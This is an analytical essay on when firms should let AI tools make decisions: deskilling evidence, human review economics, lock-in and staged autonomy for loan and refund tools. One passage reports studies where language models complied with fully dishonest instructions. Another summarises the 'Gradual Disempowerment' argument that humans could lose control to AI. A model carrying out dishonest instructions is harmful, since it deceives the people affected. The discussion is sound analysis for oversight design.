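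Sampled checks can show the bank that its tool makes mistakes, but they don't prevent most of them. If the reviewer properly checks a random 160 of the week's 1,000 applications, there is a 97% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 20 errors. Even if she recognises only 40% of the errors she sees, she has a 73% chance of finding at least one in a week and will almost certainly find one within a month. The bank could then start to work out why the tool makes mistakes, but about 17 of the 20 errors each week would fall outside the sample and take effect.

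Appeals can catch some of a machine's errors. Rejected loan applicants have a strong reason to look for mistakes and often know facts that the tool lacks, so a reviewer who handles appeals can focus on cases that are more likely to contain errors. But applicants don't appeal when they are wrongly approved, so the bank would still need to review a sample of its approvals.

None of this fully answers Green. If a firm has chosen the wrong target for its tool, careful review of each score won't correct that. Better review also costs money, and a firm that has to pay for longer checks, training and appeals may save little by using the tool.

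## What firms lose when people stop deciding

When a firm automates a decision, it may lose the skill to do the task, the knowledge needed to change it, clear responsibility for the results, and the practical ability to return the decision to people. A firm can budget for longer checks, training and appeals, but these losses appear only when it needs its people to do something they no longer can.

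Suppose a bank has 12 officers who decide on loans to small businesses, each handling 20 applications a week. It buys a tool that makes these decisions alone, moves nine officers to other work and keeps three to deal with complaints. After two years, the three are slow to judge whether a seasonal business such as a campsite can make its repayments in winter. Then energy prices double. The tool keeps approving bakeries whose old accounts look healthy, and nobody at the bank knows which criteria to change, because officers used to learn that by handling such cases themselves. When the loans go bad, the directors blame the officer who signs the monthly report, although she neither chose the criteria nor saw most of the loans. They decide to have officers make the decisions again, but the three who remain are out of practice and would have to handle all 240 applications a week.

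Each loss in this hypothetical department makes the next more likely, though the bank could have stopped the process at several points. Most of the direct evidence is about skill.

### Skills that people stop using

Engineers worried about lost skills long before offices had AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. She also has to take over when the process is behaving oddly, which takes more skill than usual.

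The knowledge behind the skill also depends on practice. According to Bainbridge, people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching without practice mostly doesn't stick. The first people to monitor an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors have no such experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. She also knew of a plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

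A loan officer has days to decide, not seconds like a pilot, and can look things up. Lost skill should therefore do less damage in a bank than in a cockpit, provided somebody notices the loss.

An accounting firm in northern Europe noticed that its accountants had lost skills only after it removed the software they relied on. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the firm, which had nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008, it began using a program that calculated depreciation on its clients' buildings, vehicles and machines. The rules were complicated because tax law and accounting practice treated these assets differently. The program was updated for every change in the law and produced reports ready for the tax office. In 2015, managers replaced it with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system couldn't do these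 calculations, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the tax and accounting values. The old program had done this automatically, and some of the accountants hadn't known the step existed. The firm had to call in the program's vendor to correct the reports. It then made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly recovering.

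The firm had taken precautions. It had made one accountant responsible for tracking changes in the rules and teaching the others, and the program could explain its calculations. But the program was so reliable that the others saw little reason to read the explanations or pay attention in training. The one accountant who had kept up with the rules left soon after the switch.

The case also shows why the knowledge needed to change a task can be harder to recover than the skill to do it. An accountant can relearn a calculation from a manual, but first somebody has to realise it is missing. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the firm introduced the program and had never mastered the finer points, so part of what the firm "lost" was knowledge they had never acquired.

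Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly after the event, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after. The wrong reports and the call to the vendor are solid evidence that the accountants had lost some of their skills, but one firm can't show how common this is. The case also doesn't show that automation was a mistake, since seven years of saved time may have outweighed two difficult years of recovery.

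### Detection rates with and without AI

Some measurements come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

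The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

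Three months is also a short time to forget a skill, and these doctors had 28 years of experience on average. They may have just looked less carefully. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking it. A careless habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill, but patients would be no better off until it was corrected.

A later Norwegian trial found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows the results beside the Polish ones, but the levels aren't comparable because the Norwegian trial counted examinations that found any polyp of at least 5 mm.

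| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first. The tool had helped them while they had it, but it hadn't taught them anything the trial could detect. The experienced doctors didn't benefit from the tool, so they may never have relied on it, which makes them a weak test of dependence. Their results are also compatible with either a fall, to as low as about 23%, or a rise, to as high as about 31%.

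Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and likewise found no decline in how well they performed examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The research so far doesn't establish deskilling as a general effect of AI, so firms should treat it as a real possibility that they can test for.

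### Three ways of working with AI

All these doctors made the final decisions themselves, so any loss of skill occurred under augmentation. An experiment with 244 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group suggests how this can happen in office work. Each consultant had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands deserved investment and write a memo to its chief executive. They had interview notes and business data, and could use a tool built on GPT-4 as they liked.

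*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges the consultants had with the tool and sorted the consultants into three groups.

| Group | Share | How they used the AI | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Worked with it at every step, questioning and revising its output | How to work with AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | Did the analysis themselves and asked for specific help | More about the business problem |
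| Self-automators | 27% | Gave it the whole task and changed little or nothing | Neither |

One centaur, for example, asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Among the self-automators, 44% (about 29 people) handed in the AI's output unaltered, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Their employer could still have said that all 244 people in the study were humans in the loop.

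Centaurs most often recommended the right brand. Cyborgs wrote equally persuasive memos, but when they asked the AI to check its own work, its response sometimes convinced them of a wrong answer. The consultants chose their own way of working, though, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because they knew more to begin with.

The evidence on learning is weaker than the evidence on behaviour. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that it came partly from follow-up interviews. A single task also can't show what years of self-automation would do to someone's career. A current model would probably choose the right brand more often than GPT-4 did, which would make the self-automators more accurate but give them no more practice.

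The bank could run into the same problem if it kept all 12 officers. A trainee who pastes each file into a chatbot and signs the recommendation isn't learning to judge loans. Her manager may not notice. Candelon and colleagues point out that someone who accepts the first draft can look the same in a firm's data as someone who argued over ten drafts and accepted the last.

### Who takes the blame

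The accountants at the northern European firm were legally responsible for tax reports they no longer checked. When the tax office asked questions, one accountant copied the answers the program suggested.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system they barely controlled (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). They protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and the valve was stuck open.

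Elish's cases show that this happens, but not how often. People near a machine can deserve blame, for example if they had the time and information to stop an error and didn't bother. The loan officer had neither, while the bank's directors chose the tool and could have changed its criteria. Blaming her therefore also leaves the cause of the bad loans in place.

A moral crumple zone requires a person to take the blame, so a firm can create one by adding a reviewer who has little control over the decisions. If the bank fully automated its small loans and named the executive who answers for the lending criteria, responsibility would be clearer than if an officer signed 240 decisions a week.

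People who instruct a machine may also feel less responsible for what it does. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies that tested this with more than 8,000 people. In one task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report. Among participants who instead set the machine a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

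Someone who writes a rule such as "report a two as a six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who chooses "profit" as the goal can make the same money without saying how. People cheated more whether they chose to delegate or had to.

In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. They didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often.

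The sums were small and the participants kept the money themselves, so the percentages don't apply to a bank, but the mechanism might. A sales director can tell a tool to maximise lending without telling it to overlook exaggerated incomes. If she asked 12 loan officers to overlook them, some would refuse and one might tell the regulator. A bank that replaces its officers loses people who could refuse, but it gains a written record of the goal she set, which would help an investigator who looked for it.

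### The cost of going back

Lock-in occurs when a firm would prefer to leave a system but stays because leaving has become too expensive. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that lost skills cause lock-in, because the vendor gains bargaining power as the customer loses knowledge.

Suppose the bank's tool at first costs as much each year as having its officers decide. The vendor can't raise its price much, because the bank would go back to using its officers. Five years later, the bank would have to spend €900,000 on recruiting and training before it could go back. Under a three-year contract, the vendor could then charge almost €300,000 a year more before the bank would save money by leaving. Competition from another vendor would limit the increase, but the bank would need people who know enough about lending to judge the other tool.

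Some banks' researchers have started to count such costs. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, a proposal from Santander's AI research lab, warn that a firm can build up "automation debt" through a series of steps that each looked safe to automate. They measure it as

automation density = working time in automated steps / total working time

If a loan takes 100 minutes of work and the credit assessment takes 40 of them, automating everything else gives a density of 60%. Automating the assessment too raises it to 100%. The proposed warning applies at 80% or above, unless a regulator requires a person to take part in at least one step.

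That exception is too generous, because the required person might be one of the three officers who are out of practice, which would leave the bank no better able to go back. The scoring for a single role can also be lenient. In one of the lab's examples, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback gets a resilience risk of about 0.61, below the limit of 0.70. The lab's own experts chose the weights and limits, so the method can help a bank consider what going back would require, but it isn't evidence of how often firms get stuck.

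### Control beyond the firm

A bank that can't resume making the decisions it has handed to AI depends on its vendor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen if most organisations were in the same position. It argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until people couldn't recover it, even without a sudden breakthrough or an AI that is hostile to people.

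According to this argument, a bank that keeps people in every decision has higher costs than one that doesn't, so it loses customers. Its directors and their competitors may all prefer human judgement and still feel forced to automate. At present, firms and governments have to take some account of what people want because they need them as workers and taxpayers. As they need people less, people lose influence, even if every automated decision is better than the human one it replaced. Firms that grow rich this way can also use their wealth to shape the law, which makes the change harder to reverse.

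In "The Turing Trap," Brynjolfsson also argues that workers lose bargaining power, but in his account the owners of the technology gain it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the owners may eventually lose control too, because owners who insist on overruling the machines fall behind those who don't.

Disempowerment depends on political choices as well as on competition, because owners and governments can still intervene. The accounting firm's managers switched off a program that their staff had come to depend on, and the firm survived. A law that requires human decisions applies to every competitor in the country, which removes much of the pressure to automate. Kulveit and colleagues accept that regulation and international coordination could help, but expect this to take much effort. A government would have to act while it still had officials who could judge the systems, and its firms might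 face foreign competitors without the same rules.

Firms have also long relied on systems that no single person understands. Nobody at a large bank could explain every loan, payment system and risk model, and the bank works anyway. But until recently, people ran most of the parts, and each could explain their own part or refuse to do it. So this history only partly answers the worry about losing those people.

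The most serious weakness is the lack of evidence at this scale. American payroll records up to June 2026 show no widespread loss of jobs to AI, so the economy doesn't yet need people noticeably less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for leaving out the mechanisms that would produce its scenario. Competitive pressure on individual firms is a plausible mechanism, but the step from many firms automating to people being unable to change course is unsupported.

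### Which losses augmentation would prevent

One study, in Poland, measured a fall in unaided performance, and two others didn't find one. Missing knowledge and dependence on a vendor have been documented at one accounting firm, but how common they are can only be inferred. The dishonesty experiments measured how delegation affects individuals, so their results extend to firms only by analogy, and disempowerment is a forecast.

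Augmentation is less reliable protection than its supporters suggest. The Polish doctors and the self-automating consultants were all working with AI when the problems arose, and a reviewer with little control is the person most likely to be blamed for a machine's mistakes. Joint work protects skill and knowledge only if people keep doing the difficult part themselves, as the centaurs did. Joint work is more useful against dishonest instructions, because an employee who takes a real part in each decision can refuse to carry them out.

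Practice can protect skill even when the tool makes nearly all the decisions. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or training them on a simulator. The bank's three officers could each decide four loans a week without seeing the tool's answer, for a total of 5% of the 240 weekly applications. This would keep them in practice, and they might notice that the bakeries were in trouble. But even at their old speed, the three could handle only 60 applications a week, so the bank would still need the tool, or nine more officers, for the rest.

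## When to let a decision tool act on its own

A firm whose staff stay in practice still has to choose which decisions to hand over to software. Suppose an online shop gets 5,000 refund requests a week and wants software to pay or refuse them without asking anyone. One example of such software is the refund-processing agents that Amazon's cloud-computing business has added to its customer-service product, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

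The evidence on accuracy, human review and lost skills suggests that the shop should let a tool like this act alone only when the objective is clear, feedback is fast and reliable, there are many similar cases, errors are small and reversible, the environment is stable, and people can take over.

### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

If the objective is unclear, the tool can score well and still serve the shop badly. For example, if the shop judges it by how quickly it closes complaints, it can pay everyone who complains. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while a revenue-protection agent blocks the larger ones. The two agents conflict because managers haven't decided how much they will pay to keep a customer happy, and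 better software won't fix that.

As with appeals against loan decisions, complaints about refunds reveal only one kind of mistake, because customers don't complain about refunds they didn't deserve. The shop therefore also has to check some of the refunds it pays.

The shop can't tell how good the tool is from a few cases. After twelve correct decisions in a row, the error rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 cases without an error, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). The cases also have to be independent, since the shop would learn little about how the tool handles laptops from three thousand returns of the same shoe.

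Large or irreversible errors can do serious harm before anyone learns that the tool is wrong. A shop that wrongly refuses to pay a customer can pay the next day, but it may never recover money it shouldn't have paid. Dayos, a software company described by IMDA, sorts its internal IT requests by how serious an error would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA doesn't report an error rate.

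A tool's past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform in an unstable environment. The shop may change its returns policy, or fraudsters may learn which excuses the tool accepts. If nobody can take over from the tool, the shop has to keep using it knowing that it is failing, or stop paying refunds.

A firm can create some of these conditions. The shop could hold each payment for 24 hours so that it could reverse more errors, and it could limit the tool to products with thousands of past returns. A board that appoints a chief executive once a decade can't do anything similar.

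### A rule for human review

Even when all six conditions hold, the shop could still have a person check each decision before it takes effect. This pays if

e × q × L > c + (1 − e) × f × M

Here e is the tool's error rate, q is the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and L is the loss from each error. Each review costs c, the reviewer wrongly overturns a share f of the tool's correct decisions, and each wrong override costs M.

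In an invented example, a shop's refund tool gets 2% of refunds wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of those errors. Each review costs $3, and the reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions, at a cost of $50 each. Review therefore costs $3 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $50 = $3.49 per refund. If an error costs $200, review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $200 = $2.40 of losses per refund, so the shop should automate. If an error costs $2,000, review prevents $24.00 of losses per refund, so the shop should keep the reviewer. Review breaks even when an error costs about $291.

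The break-even point would rise to about $426 if the reviewer caught only 41% of errors, as managers did in the org-chart experiment. A more accurate tool also weakens the case for review. With a loss of $200 per error, review pays only if the tool's error rate is above 2.9%, and with a loss of $2,000, only if it is above 0.29%.

Review also costs more when reviewers are busy, because time spent on one case makes the others wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the cost of a review. If the Christmas rush raised the shop's cost per review from $3 to $6, the break-even loss would be about $541. When staff can't review every case that deserves it, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that they should review those with the largest expected saving.

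Many firms have software flag suspicious cases and send only those to a person. Then q is the share of errors the software flags multiplied by the share of flagged errors the person corrects. If both are 80%, q is 64%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this arrangement for the American food-assistance programme. When reviewers corrected 60% of the flagged errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target, and when they corrected all of them, 21 did. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors the software missed, raised those numbers to 24 and 27.

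The idea behind the rule is older than AI. In 1985 the quality engineer Emmanuel Papadakis described the statistician W. E. Deming's criterion that a factory should inspect either every item or none. Deming hoped that factories would improve until they could stop inspecting, but several that Papadakis examined never reached that point. Some decisions may likewise always need review.

A light check can sometimes beat both of Deming's options. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written drafts. Each lookup took three minutes, and each missed error meant ten lost hours. Nine lookups caught every planted error but took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts were faulty. A single lookup caught 32% of the errors. If 2% of drafts are faulty, a single lookup takes three minutes and saves an average of 0.02 × 0.32 × 600 = 3.8 minutes,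 while the full check takes 27 minutes and saves 12. The 32% comes from only 25 faulty drafts, but the shop could easily try something similar, such as having a reviewer confirm that the returned parcel arrived and skip the rest of the file.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up errors as if they were unrelated, but software can make the same error in every case. Suppose an update causes the tool to treat non-refundable tickets as refundable. If it pays out on 5,000 of them at $60 each, the shop loses $300,000. Twenty human reviewers are unlikely to all start making the same mistake at the same time.

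Review is therefore worth more than the rule implies, because one discovery can prevent thousands of later errors. But the shop can get most of this benefit by reviewing a random sample. For example, a reviewer might check 50 refunds a day and recognise the fault in 40% of the affected refunds she sees. If the fault affects one refund in ten, she has an 87% chance of finding it on the first day. Deming's criterion depended on similar monitoring, since he assumed that everything reaching the inspector came from a process that was in control.

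Rare, very large losses are easy to leave out of L. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $200 and the other costs $1 million. The average loss is then about $1,200, which is high enough to justify review. But a shop that has seen 500 errors has a 61% chance of not yet having had a $1 million one, in which case it would probably set L at $200 and automate. Capping the size of automatic refunds would be a cheaper way to protect the shop than reviewing everything.

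The rule also leaves out the value of the skills that reviewers keep by practising, and it counts only the shop's money. If the tool wrongly refuses a customer $150 and she gives up, the shop gains $150. An honest calculation would include her loss, but a shop has little incentive to include it. Laws can protect customers regardless of the calculation. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

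### Average accuracy and consistency

The error rate in the rule is an average, and two tools with similar averages can behave very differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated from the results how often it would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

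The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter test, which required 16 correct tries in a row. Small gaps between models also widened, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter test.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right. The shop could catch many of the inconsistent answers by running its tool several times on each refund and having a person decide when the answers differ. This wouldn't reveal an error the tool makes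 every time, such as a wrong answer about gift cards, because the answers would all agree.

The results also complicate the condition that a firm should have many similar cases. When one of the better models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed only one of them. A test on one version of a case is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

Different companies' models also tended to fail the same questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A shop that uses one company's model to check another's may get less protection than it expects.

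These figures aren't estimates of how often a refund tool would fail, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which would still matter to a shop whose tool has to judge photographs of damaged goods. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found a similar gap in agents, whose reliability had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

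An average can also hide the errors that matter most. A tool that reads every field of an invoice correctly except the bank account number will have a high average score but pay the wrong person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore recommends a separate maximum error rate for each critical item, so that high accuracy on other items can't make up for exceeding it.

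### Two proposals from 2026

Two frameworks published in 2026 include some of the drawbacks that the review rule omits. *When Not to Automate*, by Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, puts each role in a bank through five tests in turn. Automation must first cut costs by at least 15%. The role must then score below 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each of four risks: loss of unwritten knowledge, reduced ability to recover from failures, exposure to regulation, and loss of trust among customers or staff.

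The first failed test determines the outcome. If a role fails the cost, knowledge or recovery test, people keep it. If it fails on regulation, AI does the work and a person supervises. If it fails on trust, AI assists and a person decides. A role that passes all five tests still gets a supervisor if its weighted average risk is 0.60 or more, since several moderate risks can add up.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply this to four invented role profiles. They would automate invoice entry, which has an average risk of 0.10, but leave sorting urgent software failures to people, because that task has no manual fallback and five other systems depend on it.

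In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu and colleagues judge what to delegate without using scores. They would delegate more to AI when a qualified person can inspect its output, when someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and when the stakes are limited. They would leave people with authority over goals, ambiguous evidence and decisions with serious consequences. They also want firms to track the effects on workers over several years. Frequent, easily checked tasks are the safest to delegate, but junior staff often develop their judgement by doing them.

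| | *When Not to Automate* | *When Does AI Augment Work?* |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of assessment | A role, with a further check on the whole process | A whole workflow |
| Main criteria | Cost, unwritten knowledge, recovery, regulation, trust | Ease of checking, reversibility, stakes, and effects on workers |
| Result | One of four outcomes | A division of work between people and AI |
| Evidence so far | Four invented role profiles | A worked example and a proposed pilot |

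Under both frameworks, cost savings alone do not justify automation. Firms must also consider how hard a decision is to reverse, and they must reassess it later. The frameworks differ on supervision. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues use it as a remedy for regulatory risk without checking whether the supervisor can catch errors, while Wu and colleagues count it only if the supervisor can actually challenge the AI.

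*When Not to Automate* also has no test for how often the tool is wrong. Its first test compares costs, so a cheap but inaccurate tool could pass. Wu and colleagues do count the cost of rework and repair, but they set no limits, so two managers could apply their criteria to the same refund tool and disagree.

Nobody has yet shown that either framework leads to better decisions. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are comparing theirs with past automation decisions but have no results yet. They did find that the thresholds could rise by at least 14% without changing the outcomes for their four roles. The outcomes therefore don't depend on the exact thresholds, but they could still be wrong. The researchers also haven't measured whether two analysts would score the same role alike. Wu and colleagues propose a pilot that would compare an AI interviewer with a human one and with a fixed questionnaire.

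### Widening autonomy in stages

The shop can't know the tool's error rates before using it, but can measure them while the tool has little authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The table shows how the shop might do this, using limits from the invented refund example.

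| Stage | What the tool does | Evidence needed to start | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Records decisions that staff don't see | Past refunds with known outcomes | – |
| Advice | Recommends a decision, and staff decide | No more errors than staff make, and stable answers on repeated runs | Errors rise above the staff's own rate |
| Capped autonomy | Decides refunds of up to $200, and $20,000 a day in total | An error rate below 2.9%, and staff who catch most planted errors | Errors in the daily sample reach 2.9%, or one error keeps recurring |
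| Wider autonomy | Decides refunds of up to $2,000 | An error rate below 0.29% on large refunds, and a successful takeover drill | A costly error, a new model or a new returns policy |

In a silent trial, often called shadow mode, the tool processes real cases with no effect on customers. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) notes that this can reveal missing data, as well as corrections that employees have been making without telling anyone. The shop shouldn't measure the tool's accuracy by how often it agrees with staff. If staff are wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect tool will disagree with them in those cases. A senior employee should judge the disagreements, and some of the agreements, without knowing which decision was the tool's.

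During the advice stage, the shop can measure how well people review. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes promoting an agent one skill at a time, when people rarely have to correct it and someone explicitly authorises the change. But a low correction rate can also mean that staff approve everything unread, as IMDA warns. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes how to tell the difference by planting wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect. If staff catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the shop can estimate q and knows how far to trust the correction rate.

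Under capped autonomy, the tool acts alone within limits, and a reviewer checks 50 random refunds a day. If she finds 40 errors in the 2,000 refunds she checks over 40 days, the shop can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 2.6%. That is under the 2.9% at which review would start to save more than it costs. The daily limit also keeps a repeated error from costing more than $20,000 before the next morning.

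A tool may be capable of more than a firm allows it to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that could repair gaps in a company's data by itself but needs approval for the riskier repairs, because a bad one could corrupt other systems. *The Integrator Advantage* goes further and lists autonomous payments, along with dismissals, among the uses that small and medium-sized firms should avoid. Ruling out all autonomous payments seems too broad, since a $20 refund and a $200,000 transfer to a supplier are both payments. A cap on the amount could allow the refund and still block the transfer.

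Letting the tool issue $2,000 refunds on its own requires much stronger evidence. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.29%, the shop would need more than 1,000 large refunds in a row without an error. If it handles only a few each week, that might take years, and by then it would probably have a different tool, so it should keep reviewing large refunds.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) treats every promotion as reversible and recommends returning a system to a silent trial if the evidence for it weakens. Firms now replace their models so often that restarting the full trial each time could keep their systems on trial permanently. IMDA suggests matching the review to the change, with a light review for reworded instructions and a full one for a new model. The shop could also shorten the live trial by first running a new model on stored refunds.

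Staged deployment is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly descriptive. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave AI coding agents only to its own employees, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies and will then include contractors. According to IMDA, the first phase helped GovTech fix technical problems and make approvals less burdensome. There was no immediate rollout to compare it with, so we don't know how many failures the stages prevented.

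Going back a stage also requires staff. If the tool handles 5,000 refunds a week and a person needs five minutes for each, returning the tool to an advisory role would require about 417 hours of staff time a week, or more than ten full-time employees. The shop should know who would do this work before it raises the cap.
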